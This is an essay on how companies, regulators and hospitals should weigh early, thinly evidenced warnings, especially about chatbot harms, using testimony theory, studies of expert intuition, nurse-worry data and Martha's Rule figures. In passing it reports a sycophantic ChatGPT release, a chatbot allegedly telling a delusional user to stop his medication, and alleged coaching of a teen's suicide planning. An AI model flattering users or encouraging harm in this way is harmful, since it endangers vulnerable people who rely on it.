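# How institutions should weigh early, evidence-poor warnings about AI-caused harm

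## What is an early warning, and what can an institution do with it?

People often report that an AI system has done harm, or is about to, before anyone can prove it. Some of the expert testers who tried a new version of ChatGPT before its release in April 2025 thought it "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication during a delusional breakdown, Gizmodo reported. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that in June 2025 OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities to a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT, and who months later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

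In each case someone close to the system, or close to a person who used it, judged that something was wrong. The testers had no failing score, the mother had no study, and the employees had found nothing that OpenAI counted as credible and imminent planning. The institution that received the warning had to respond anyway, because leaving things as they were was also a response. These three cases are not a fair sample of warnings, though. The public knows about the testers and the employees because later events bore them out, and it doesn't hear about a reviewer who worries about a user who then does nothing.

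An early warning is a report that a harm is occurring or likely, made before there is systematic evidence such as a controlled study or a count of incidents relative to the number of people who used the product. A complaint about something ten years old is therefore still early if nobody has studied it. The institution may be the company that built the system, a regulator, a police force, a school or a hospital.

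### Warnings as testimony

Most early warnings reach an institution as testimony, in which a person tells others that something is so and offers their word as a reason to believe it. Philosophers disagree about what else the definition should require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an influential account by C. A. J. Coady, which has three conditions. First, the statement must be evidence for what it asserts, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. Second, the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Third, the statement must bear on an unsettled question and be directed to people who need evidence on it.

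Under Coady's conditions, the mother in Utah testifies when she says her son had a breakdown, but she may not be testifying when she says a chatbot made him worse, because she may lack the competence to tell. An institution that adopted these conditions could rule out her second claim as testimony before weighing it. Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey object that a speaker whom the hearer knows to be wildly unreliable still testifies, only badly. Their view is more useful for judging warnings because it lets the hearer assess the speaker's reliability instead of making it part of the definition of testimony.

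Lackey also separates what the speaker does from what the hearer receives. An act of communication can be testimony for the hearer if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey some information, whatever the speaker meant by it. This includes warnings that nobody addressed to an institution. A person who posts online about a bad experience with a chatbot may only be venting, but *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses such posts to look for new harms. Its software sorts large numbers of them into categories, so it can detect a problem as soon as people start to describe it in public, sooner than incident databases that rely on formal documents or press coverage.

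Automated flags fit the definition less well, because software that marks a conversation as violent does not give testimony in the philosophers' sense. Testimony begins when a reviewer reads the conversation and tells a colleague that the user is a cause for concern.

### Three ways to be short of evidence

Early warnings often rest on few cases. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts the Utah complaint among seven to the FTC alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. Seven complaints about products with hundreds of millions of users are not enough to calculate a rate. Nobody knows how many people had the same experience and told no one, or how many of the delusions would have appeared anyway. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two mistakes people make with raw counts like this. They mistake sparse or missing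 data for an absence of harm, and they mistake a more widely used system for a more harmful one. Its remedies include stating the level of confidence in an estimate and sometimes giving no estimate at all.

When an institution has too few cases to assess a warning, it can collect more. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a standing channel where people can report harm they believe a particular AI system has caused them, so that someone can notice patterns across the reports.

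A warning may instead lack a known mechanism. A dozen families might report that a relative became paranoid after weeks of talking to a chatbot, without knowing whether the cause was the chatbot's flattery, lost sleep, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, or something unrelated to the chatbot. Drug regulators do not require a known mechanism before they investigate. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines a safety signal as information suggesting a new and potentially causal association between a treatment and an event, and the definition does not mention how the treatment produces the event. More reports of the same kind will not reveal the mechanism, but experiments might, for example by running the same conversation with the suspected feature switched on and then off.

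The person giving a warning may also be sure that something is wrong but unable to say why. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes this problem in model development, where it can be "very hard to pick up on just what is off" and testers end up trying to talk themselves into thinking the model is good or bad. *Themes from Testimonial Injustice and Trust* (Altanian and Baghramian, 2021) summarises a related argument by the philosopher Charlotte Knowles about testimony on gendered violence. Knowles argues that some witnesses cannot yet make assertions. They are still trying to articulate an understanding that is partly bodily and emotional, and a hearer who waits for a finished statement will wrongly disbelieve them. Knowles wants hearers to attend to the social, physical and emotional conditions in which witnesses can articulate that understanding.

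A product tester's experience is very different from that of a victim of violence, but the same practical advice applies. A tester who can say only that a model feels wrong may well be able to find the five conversations that caused the feeling if given an afternoon and a colleague who asks good questions, but a meeting just before a launch is a poor place to try.

### Who warns, and what they claim

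The source of a warning partly determines which of these gaps to expect. Users and their families can compare how the user is now with how he was a year ago, but they seldom know how the system works or what it does with anyone else. The company's staff can see the system and many users' conversations, but they never meet those users. An outside expert, such as a psychiatrist with several patients who tell similar stories, knows the ordinary course of an illness and can compare cases, but usually has no access to the company's records.

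With an automated flag that people read, software selects the text before anyone judges it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described this sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister about the Tumbler Ridge account. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and warranted a referral to the police. Reviewers in such a system see only what the software passes on, and somebody has already decided how alarming a conversation must be to reach them. O'Leary committed the company to reassessing those thresholds periodically.

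Any of these people may warn that a harm happened, that a particular system caused it, or that a harm will happen. A hospital record can show that a breakdown happened. Showing that a chatbot caused it requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot. Showing that a user will turn violent requires knowing, among other things, how often people who write such messages do what they describe.

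A single report can give strong evidence that harm occurred but weak evidence of what caused it. Matthew Raine told US senators in September 2025 that ChatGPT had gone from "homework helper" to "suicide coach" for his 16-year-old son Adam, who had died that April. Nobody doubts the death, but the claim that ChatGPT coached Adam in planning it is an allegation in the family's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). A complete transcript would show what the chatbot wrote, but part of the causal question would stay open because the transcript could not show what Adam would have done without the chatbot. The Utah complaint has the same weakness. A mother is an excellent witness to her son's breakdown, but a man who is becoming delusional may also spend more time with a chatbot because he is ill. In that case, the illness explains the conversations at least as much as the other way around.

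When a death is certain, people can become too confident that a chatbot caused it. Doubt about the cause can also lead an official who means "we cannot show that the chatbot did this" to behave as though nothing had happened. Judging what happened separately from what caused it also helps institutions find faults worth fixing whatever the cause. If a chatbot tells a delusional man to stop taking his medicine, its makers need to fix that, even if he would have stopped anyway.

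Reports of past harm are also evidence about future harm. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), every serious incident may have antecedents in less severe ones. If so, a complaint about a minor harm is some evidence that a serious one will follow, though perhaps very weak evidence, since most minor incidents could still lead to nothing worse.

### Four outcomes

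If the facts ever come out, the warning will have ended in one of four ways.

| | The institution acted | The institution did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm was real** | True warning acted on | Miss |
| **The harm was not there** | False alarm acted on | False alarm rightly dismissed |

A miss is a true warning that the institution did not act on. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that was not there. It does most of its damage when the institution acts on it, for instance by sending the police to someone who was writing a crime novel. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies of environmental and health hazards, uses similar terms. Its "false negatives" are cases in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action, and its "false positives" are cases in which a government's precautionary regulation later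 turned out to be unnecessary.

These labels grade the outcome, and a sensible decision can have a bad one. An institution that weighs a thin warning carefully and sets it aside has still produced a miss if the harm turns out to be real. Some of the outcomes are also hard to tell apart in practice. When a company reports a user to the police and no attack follows, the police may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent. A miss that ends in a shooting, by contrast, is plain to everyone. (A miss that spreads a little harm over a great many users can stay hidden for years.)

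Missing fewer true warnings usually means acting on more false ones, and vice versa, because the two are hard to tell apart when they arrive. Suppose a company receives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true, and its staff score each one from 1 to 10 for how serious it looks. The true warnings score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. If the company acts on every score of 8 or more, it might act on 20 true warnings and 40 false ones, and miss 30 true ones. If it lowers the bar to 5, it might act on 45 true warnings and 255 false ones, and miss 5 true ones. The lower bar catches 25 more true warnings but adds 215 needless interventions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

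The company can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling the warnings apart, which requires learning more about each one before deciding. That takes people and money, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises weighing the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them.

### Believing, investigating and acting

An institution has many options between acting on a warning and discarding it. Arguments about these options often stall over what "believe" means. Bolinger distinguishes three senses of the word in *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, an essay about accusations of sexual assault. To believe can mean to be highly confident that a claim is true, to close the inquiry and use the claim as a premise from then on, or to trust a source in the sense of taking its word as evidence.

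Bolinger describes a screen that displays the true temperature in Death Valley 74 per cent of the time and a random number otherwise. Someone who knows this and sees "80" can trust the screen and still be only about 74 per cent sure that it is 80 degrees there. People can trust a speaker in the same way, by counting what she tells them as evidence, and still investigate whether it is true.

An investigation can start from less than that. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* builds on earlier philosophers' distinction between belief and acceptance. Belief responds to evidence, and on the standard view nobody can believe something at will. Accepting a claim means using it as a premise in deciding what to do, perhaps only in one setting. A person can choose to do this for practical reasons without being particularly confident that the claim is true. In Soter's example, a lawyer believes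 her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while she argues the case. Similarly, an engineer who doubts the complaint from Utah can accept it for a week as a basis for inquiry, even if she doesn't think it more likely true than false. She supposes it is right, works out what the chat logs would then contain, and checks them.

Drug regulators have a procedure for handling early warnings. To count as a signal, information must be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action", so regulators first decide whether to check it and only later decide what to do about the drug. Under the European Medicines Agency's rules, the signal goes through validation, confirmation, prioritisation and assessment. The agency's safety committee may then recommend only routine monitoring for now, ask the manufacturer for more data, call for new product information or a letter to doctors, or have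 governments start a formal review. The committee adopts a recommendation every time it discusses the signal. Everyone involved should keep a record of decisions and reasons, so a warning that came to nothing should still be on file when a similar one arrives.

Manufacturers usually get two months to send their data, and the committee then has another 60 days to assess it. That pace may suit a side effect that emerges over years, but it is too slow for a reviewer who fears an attack next week. In an emergency, an institution may have to act on a claim that it does not believe. A school that receives a bomb threat empties the building even if the head teacher thinks it is a hoax, because an hour outside does little harm and people could die if the head teacher is wrong. An institution can also be quite certain that a report is true and rightly do nothing, if the harm is slight and every remedy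 would be worse.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, asks public bodies neither to dismiss emerging AI harms because the data are incomplete nor to claim more certainty than the data allow. One of the twelve lessons the European Environment Agency drew from its historical cases is that institutions should act to reduce potential harm when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". An institution can meet this standard without believing the warning. How strong the grounds must be depends on the action, since grounds that justify reading a user's chat logs may be far too weak to justify calling the police.

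## When is a person's word, or hunch, a reason to believe?

An institution can look into a warning without believing it, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the warning while it checks, or when there is nothing to check. Suppose a stranger emails an AI company's complaints desk to say that her brother has stopped sleeping and thinks a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. The desk has never heard of either of them and has no information beyond the email.

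### A complaint from a stranger

Philosophers disagree about whether the email alone gives the desk a reason to believe her. Reductionists think it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if he has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately come from more testimony. His belief then reduces to what he has perceived, remembered and inferred. He heard her say it, he remembers that people who told him such things were mostly right, and he infers that it is probably true. The view is usually named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, though *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien, 2020) treats the reductionist reading as one interpretation of what he wrote. Hume valued testimony, and *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes him calling it "even necessary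 to human life".

Anti-reductionists, such as Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and more recently Coady, hold that a hearer has a right to believe what people tell him unless he has some reason to doubt it. Reid compared testimony to perception, which people rely on without first proving it reliable. He thought that God or nature had also disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when a speaker is untrustworthy.

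Reductionism seems to rule out too much. A traveller in a new country asks a passer-by for directions and hears that her hotel is three blocks down the road. She seems entitled to believe it, although she knows nothing about the passer-by and little about how honestly people there answer such questions. She could rely on evidence that people generally tell the truth, but Coady argues that nobody can collect that evidence without relying on what other people say. She would have to ask Bill to confirm what Alice said, then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable. Some reductionists reply that the setting gives the traveller reason to believe the answer, since a passer-by gains nothing by sending a tourist the wrong way.

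Critics of anti-reductionism say that it permits gullibility. Elizabeth Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Lackey imagines finding a notebook that aliens have dropped. It seems to be written in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the blogger or the notebook, but would be foolish to believe either.

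A complaints desk is more like the blog reader than the traveller, because anyone can write in under any name, and some people write because they want a refund or plan to sue. That favours the reductionist, but reductionism justifies only suspending judgement, not disbelieving the sister. If the desk files her email under "probably untrue" because it knows nothing about her, it gives her a credibility deficit, meaning it believes her less than its evidence supports.

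In practice, the two views would lead the desk to make much the same checks. A reductionist would look for independent support, such as a chat log that fits her dates or a record showing that similar complaints mostly held up when checked. A desk that has never checked any complaints has no such record, and is judging each one by impressions it formed from other unchecked complaints. It can fix this by investigating a random sample. An anti-reductionist would begin by believing her and look for reasons to stop, such as finding that the same text had arrived from forty addresses. When the email contains nothing that anyone can check, the anti-reductionist would believe it and the reductionist would not. That difference hardly matters if the desk is only deciding whether to write back, but the anti-reductionist's presumption seems too weak on its own to justify locking the brother's account.

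Some philosophers hold a hybrid view, on which the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, but the speaker must also be reliable. This suits an institution better than either of the pure views because it sets a low bar for considering a stranger's warning and directs attention to how reliable she is.

Suspending judgement can still hurt the speaker. Altanian and Baghramian cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that not being believed is "an insult and it may be an injury". The desk can avoid most of the insult by writing back to ask when the brother stopped sleeping and whether he is safe.

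Elizabeth Fricker also objects to treating all testimony as one kind. Most people are very reliable about what music they like and much less reliable about politics. The desk should therefore ask what the sister is likely to be reliable about. She probably knows whether her brother is sleeping. Her view of what the chatbot did to him is closer to a hunch, which needs a separate test.

### When a hunch carries information

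The best-known account of when to trust intuition comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements were often good, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his running experiments in which intuition went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the answer comes to mind without the steps that led to it. People do the same thing when they can tell from a friend's voice on the phone that the friend is tired.

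A hunch deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues to what happens next, even if nobody can name them. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen enough fires to learn them. The environment can be regular without being certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill still improves their chances.

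Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands.

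Neither condition requires the expert to explain her judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. By discussing particular cases with them in detail, the researchers identified a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second study confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital, and the cues became the basis of a training course. An institution that ignored those nurses until they could explain their judgments would have lost good information.

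A person's confidence is a much worse guide. It depends largely on whether the pieces of a story fit together, and flimsy evidence that repeats itself fits together well. A father who has read twenty similar posts about a chatbot may feel much surer than before, though the posts may all go back to one news story. Kahneman and Klein warn that people state such judgements too strongly and that others then believe them more than they should. A complaints desk will make this mistake if it sorts its emails by how insistent they are.

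### A tester, a parent and a forecaster

An experienced tester who says a new model feels off is reporting an anomaly, and Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise anomalies as a mark of real expertise. Her environment is fairly regular, because a model's patterns of tone and phrasing recur across thousands of answers. If she has compared many versions, she has had practice, and she can get quick feedback by rerunning old prompts. When she says the model's manner has changed, she is probably right.

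A tester who warns that a change will make users dependent on the model is predicting something she may never have seen happen. Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar, and neither she nor the people around her can easily tell where the skill ends. The testers who told OpenAI that its April 2025 model felt slightly off were mostly within their skill, because they were describing the model rather than predicting its effects on users. A company could measure how good its testers' hunches are by writing them down before each launch and scoring them a few months later.

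A reviewer who fears that a user will turn violent is in a weaker position than the tester, because he may read hundreds of alarming conversations without ever learning what the people who wrote them went on to do.

A parent has watched one person for years and finds out daily whether she read his mood correctly, so when she says that he has changed, she meets both conditions about as well as anyone could. She has had no such practice in telling what changed him, because she has one child and has seen this happen once. She may even be in the typhoid doctor's position. Suppose she fears that the chatbot is isolating her son and questions him about it every evening. If he then avoids her and talks to the chatbot more, her fear will seem to have come true, and she will not easily see her own part in it.

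Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition are a regular environment and practice with feedback. Someone who forecasts a harm that has never happened has had no practice or feedback in predicting it, and usually cannot show that the environment is regular either. His gut feeling therefore deserves very little weight, however distinguished he is. So does an executive's gut feeling that nothing will go wrong, because she has no more experience of such a harm than he has. But these conditions apply only to intuitions, and a forecaster may also have an argument. If he can say which capability would cause the harm and by what steps, other people can test each step, and his lack of practice matters less.

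### Worry on hospital wards

Hospitals have studied unexplained worry in some detail, because nurses often fear for a patient before the measurements show a problem. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of adult wards and grouped 170 signs that had worried nurses into ten general indicators. Most were things a nurse could point to, such as a change in breathing or new pain, but the last was knowing that something was wrong without being able to say why.

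That last indicator appeared in 11 of the 13 studies of how staff recognised a decline, and in none of the five that analysed calls to emergency teams. Nurses who call for help on a hunch may give a more acceptable reason, in which case the records understate how often hunches prompt calls. The review found that worry can come before any change in vital signs, but it could not determine how often worry was mistaken or whether patients did better when nurses could call a team on worry alone.

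A later Dutch score for nurses' worry uses nine indicators, listed in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*. They match the review's ten, except that they omit knowing without a reason. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) report in *The fifth vital sign?* that a prospective study of the score concluded that it improved on calling criteria based on vital signs. They then tested plain worry at the Mayo Clinic, where they asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and to update the rating if it changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts, covering 3,185 patients.

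The nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations, either by giving a score of 3 or 4, or by giving a 2 and asking a clinician to come. Three reviewers who didn't know the scores then read the records, and a majority of them confirmed 380, so on that measure 23 per cent were false alarms. Nurses in their first year were right 68 per cent of the time and the others 79 per cent, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

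The false alarms look far more numerous if only a transfer to intensive care counts as a real deterioration. On an average day 0.15 per cent of patients needed a transfer, compared with 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8 per cent after a 4. The likelihood ratio (how many times more likely such a score was before a transfer than otherwise) was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a 4 alone. These are very strong signals, yet about 94 per cent of the highest scores were not followed by a transfer within a day. Both false-alarm figures are correct. Many patients who deteriorate recover on the ward, some because a nurse spoke up, so counting only transfers misses many cases where the nurse was right.

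The study has some weaknesses. Nurses called a clinician more than nine times out of ten when their worry rose, and those calls could themselves have led to transfers, which would make the worry look more predictive than it was. The reviewers examined only cases that nurses had flagged, so they may not have counted some deteriorations that nurses missed. The hospital's nurses are also carefully selected and highly trained.

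### When families raise the alarm

Even when Mayo nurses gave their worry the highest score, a clinician came to the bedside in only 43 per cent of cases. In England, Martha's Rule now lets patients, families and staff ask for a rapid review if they think a patient is getting worse and cannot get the ward to respond. When staff ask, a different team does the review. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who a coroner found would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to National Health Executive's *Martha’s Rule enabling earlier intervention and saving lives nationwide*.

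The scheme received 16,160 calls between September 2024 and May 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule*. Of these, 4,986 (31 per cent) concerned a patient who was acutely deteriorating, and 2,965 (18 per cent) led to a change in treatment, including 664 transfers. The 69 per cent that did not concern an acutely deteriorating patient were false alarms in the strict sense. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the calls up to March by who made them.

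| Who called | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share with no acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 71% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 80% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 40% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 68% |

Calls from staff were about twice as likely to be right as calls from families. That fits the idea that practice matters, although staff can also deal with lesser problems in other ways and may save these calls for serious ones. But families called five times as often, and their calls accounted for 65 per cent of the deteriorations, so a hospital that listened only to staff would have missed most of the true warnings.

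Of the 9,145 strict false alarms, meaning calls with no acute deterioration, 3,340 involved another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a medication problem, and a similar number were about poor communication. The burden on hospitals was small, as the sites that reported data for March 2026 received five or six calls each that month.

Callers often noticed something that the ward's score had not captured. Wards routinely combine heart rate, temperature and similar readings into this score, which staff use to spot patients who are getting worse. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 81 per cent of those cases the score was too low to trigger a review, but more than two thirds of the patients with low scores then had a transfer or another change in treatment.

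Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show how many of those patients the ward would have caught a few hours later anyway. The teams who judged whether a patient was deteriorating also knew that someone was worried, unlike the reviewers at the Mayo Clinic. NHS England publishes the figures as management information, not as a statistical comparison, and advises caution in interpreting them. A national evaluation of outcomes is still to come, according to NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). The health service is expanding the scheme without waiting for that evaluation. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the scheme will reach every emergency department by March 2028.

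Accuracy has fallen as the scheme has grown. In NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025), 41 per cent of calls concerned an acute deterioration. Subtracting the calls in that report from the March 2026 totals leaves about 26 per cent for the next eight months. Hospitals changed how they recorded outcomes during 2025, which may explain part of the drop. A drop is also to be expected as more people learn that they can call, since the first callers to a little-known helpline are likely to be the most alarmed.

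### From the ward to the chatbot

Hospital evidence supports some warnings about AI much better than others. A family that invokes Martha's Rule need only say that the patient is getting worse, and a clinician can examine the patient to find out why. The sister who emailed the AI company makes a similar claim when she writes that her brother has stopped sleeping, and the record of family callers is a reason to take that part of her email seriously. That record doesn't support her belief that the chatbot is responsible. The company is also much worse placed than a hospital to check on him, because it can read what he typed but cannot see whether he has eaten or slept.

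Romero-Brufau and colleagues think nurses are well placed to learn such patterns because they observe patients closely and repeatedly and get rapid, consistent feedback. A patient who worries a nurse at noon has often recovered or deteriorated by the next morning, so the nurse soon learns whether the worry was justified. By contrast, a person may become dependent on a chatbot over a year in which he also loses his job and stops seeing his friends, and nobody can then say with confidence what the chatbot contributed. A tester who predicted the dependence may be working somewhere else by then.

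The signs of sepsis also change little from year to year, so a nurse can keep using what she learned as a trainee. But a company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times a year, and a cue that a tester learned on the old model may mean nothing on the new one.

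## Why do institutions disbelieve warnings that are true?

In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. When she tells Dickie's father, Herbert, he answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts," and Ripley gets away with the murder.

Marge has no proof, so Herbert would be wrong to treat Ripley as a convicted murderer on her word. But she knows Dickie's habits better than almost anyone, and people who know someone that well can often tell whether something has happened to him. Herbert could have asked what made her suspicious. Instead he dismisses her suspicion as a kind of thinking he gives no weight, and the conversation ends.

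### Deficits with and without prejudice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses this scene to introduce the idea in her title. (She is not the Elizabeth Fricker who objects to treating all testimony as one kind.) Miranda Fricker thinks a hearer should match the credibility he gives a speaker to the evidence that she is telling the truth, and if he gives her less, she has a credibility deficit. In Fricker's central case, the deficit is a testimonial injustice exactly when it results from the hearer's identity prejudice, which is prejudice against the speaker as a member of some social group.

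Herbert can disbelieve Marge without disliking her. Fricker allows that he may mean well, since he sees that Marge is under great strain and thinks he is helping her take a more objective view. Complaints staff can likewise dismiss a true warning in a polite email.

Other credibility deficits are innocent. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to his opinion about a debate in ethics. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department, so she has underrated him through bad luck. Fricker thinks that even if a careless web search caused the mistake, it would be stupid but not unjust. Her later paper *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* describes a flight attendant who ignores a bossy passenger's instructions about a sick man until he realises she is a nurse.

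The sick man is just as badly off when the mistake is innocent, but the two kinds of mistake need different remedies. The flight attendant only needed to ask the passenger how she knew what to do. Asking Marge how she knew would not have helped her much, because Herbert already knew how close she was to his son and discounted what she said anyway.

Giving two groups' warnings different weight is also not prejudice when the record supports it. Staff who asked for a review under Martha's Rule were right about twice as often as families, so a hospital that knew nothing else about two calls could reasonably give a nurse's call more weight than a family's. Luzzi's *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* quotes the definition from Fricker's book, which says a stereotype is prejudicial when it resists counter-evidence because of "an ethically bad affective investment". A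 hospital would hold such a stereotype if it knew that most of the true warnings had come from families and still treated relatives as hysterical.

### How large is a deficit?

In *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, Pettigrew (2023) describes Cal, a visitor to Glasgow who is looking for Central station and thinks it equally likely to be on his left or his right. Elspeth, a local, tells him it is on the right. Cal's evidence about people who give directions supports 85 per cent confidence that she is correct, and he would be that confident if a man had told him. But he is prejudiced about women's sense of direction, so he is only 70 per cent confident.

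The gap between 85 and 70 per cent confidence is larger than it looks. Cal started at even odds, so being 85 per cent confident means treating Elspeth's word as about 5.7 times likelier if the station is on the right than if it is on the left. At 70 per cent, he treats it as only 2.3 times likelier. If a company applied the same discount to a warning about a harm it had thought 10 per cent likely, it would become only 21 per cent confident that the harm is real, when it should be about 39 per cent confident. Whether that changes what the company does depends on how confident it must be before it acts.

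Pettigrew can stipulate the correct figure, but an institution has to estimate it by checking how past warnings turned out. If 60 per cent of relatives' past complaints had proved true, and reviewers gave new ones an average 35 per cent chance of being true, the reviewers would be underrating relatives. To find out whether prejudice was the cause, the institution could give reviewers the same complaint under different names.

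In Pettigrew's second version of the story, Cal's evidence is so mixed that any confidence between 80 and 90 per cent is a reasonable response to a stranger's directions. He becomes 81 per cent confident when a woman gives him directions and 89 per cent confident when a man does. Pettigrew thinks Cal still wrongs the women, even though Cal gives nobody less credibility than the evidence supports. If Cal followed directions only when he was at least 85 per cent sure, he would follow every man's and no woman's, and he could defend each decision on its own. An institution could detect this pattern only by comparing many decisions.

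A reviewer can favour one group without ever making an unreasonable judgement, and early warnings leave far more room for this than street directions do. Two careful people could read the same complaint about a chatbot and reasonably put the chance that it is true at 20 and 60 per cent.

### What the hearer does wrong

It is puzzling that Cal wrongs Elspeth and not just himself, since he misses out on knowledge while she still knows where the station is. Bad consequences can't fully explain why disbelieving someone wrongs them. Pettigrew imagines a police officer who hears a woman report that her husband has threatened her. The officer doesn't believe her because he thinks women overreact, but he sends a patrol because the protocol requires one. He has still wronged her, even though she gets the same help as if he had believed her.

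Fricker argues that hearers disbelieve a speaker because they treat her as a thing. She borrows a distinction between a source of information, such as a thermometer, and an informant, who takes part in a shared effort to find something out. She says prejudice reduces the speaker from informant to mere source, and compares this to sexual objectification. Pettigrew replies that Herbert doesn't even use Marge as a source, because he would have begun to suspect Ripley if he had read her the way people read a thermometer.

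Gaile Pohlhaus argues instead that the hearer treats the speaker as derivative, an extension of himself whose word counts only when it fits his own outlook. This explains Herbert well. He had trusted Ripley with money and an important errand, so believing Marge would have meant admitting that he had misjudged Ripley. Pettigrew accepts that the account can fit Herbert but says it doesn't fit Cal, who has nothing at stake in where the station is. The account is too narrow as a general definition, but it describes a common danger in institutions. A company that has just told the public its model is safe has a motive like Herbert's for doubting a tester who says it isn't.

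Rachel Fraser thinks the wrong lies in inequality. On her view, justice requires citizens to meet as equals, and a hearer prevents this when he treats a speaker according to assumptions that help to rank one social group below another. Pettigrew thinks this is nearly right, but adds that the ranking must be unwarranted, because some people, such as informers for a murderous regime, have earned their low standing.

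He also changes whose equality is at stake. Suppose Elspeth is wearing a mountaineering society's badge, so Cal's evidence supports 99 per cent confidence, but he is only 90 per cent confident. Although he trusts her sense of direction far more than his own and hardly treats her as an inferior, he is relying on a general assumption that women are worse at this than men. When nobody knows how skilled a particular man and woman are, that assumption gives the woman less credibility than the man, so they can't meet as equals.

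Pettigrew's version seems the best of these accounts because it also covers the case in which all of Cal's judgements are reasonable. It may still leave out the cases Luzzi describes, in which hearers accept what a woman says as true but assume she has no good reasons for believing it. An institution with that attitude might record a mother's complaint accurately but never ask her how she knows.

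### How institutions stop listening

In April 1993 a white gang stabbed Stephen Lawrence to death at a bus stop in London. His friend Duwayne Brooks, who was also Black, escaped and was the chief witness. Fricker's *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* draws on Sir William Macpherson's public inquiry to describe how the police treated Brooks. They assumed that there had been a fight and that he was part of the trouble. The only senior officer who arrived before the ambulance did not try to find out from him what had happened. Nobody suggested that he help search the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been. No jury convicted any of the attackers until 2012.

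Fricker says the police silenced Brooks in two ways. They mistook his agitation for hostility, so they didn't properly hear what he told them, and they didn't bother to ask him much. The second kind of silencing is harder to detect afterwards because nobody records the questions they didn't ask. If a company audits the complaints it rejected, it will still miss the people it never invited to complain.

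The inquiry concluded that London's police force was institutionally racist. Fricker argues that this can be true of an institution even when its members are not prejudiced in private. She compares them to the administrator of a music society who can never park near his home on rehearsal nights. As a resident, he wouldn't mind if the society folded, but as its administrator he works sincerely for its future. Similarly, an officer may go along with racist jokes and stereotypes at work because refusing would feel like leaving the group. An officer quoted in the inquiry's report said that white colleagues met Black people only in confrontations and based their view of all Black people on those meetings. Staff who meet a company's users only through complaints and abuse reports could develop a similarly distorted view of them.

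Fricker also thinks that prejudice on a complaints panel or tribunal reduces people's political freedom, because freedom depends on being able to contest wrongful treatment. If a tribunal tends not to believe members of a certain group, an employer who knows this can mistreat them at little risk.

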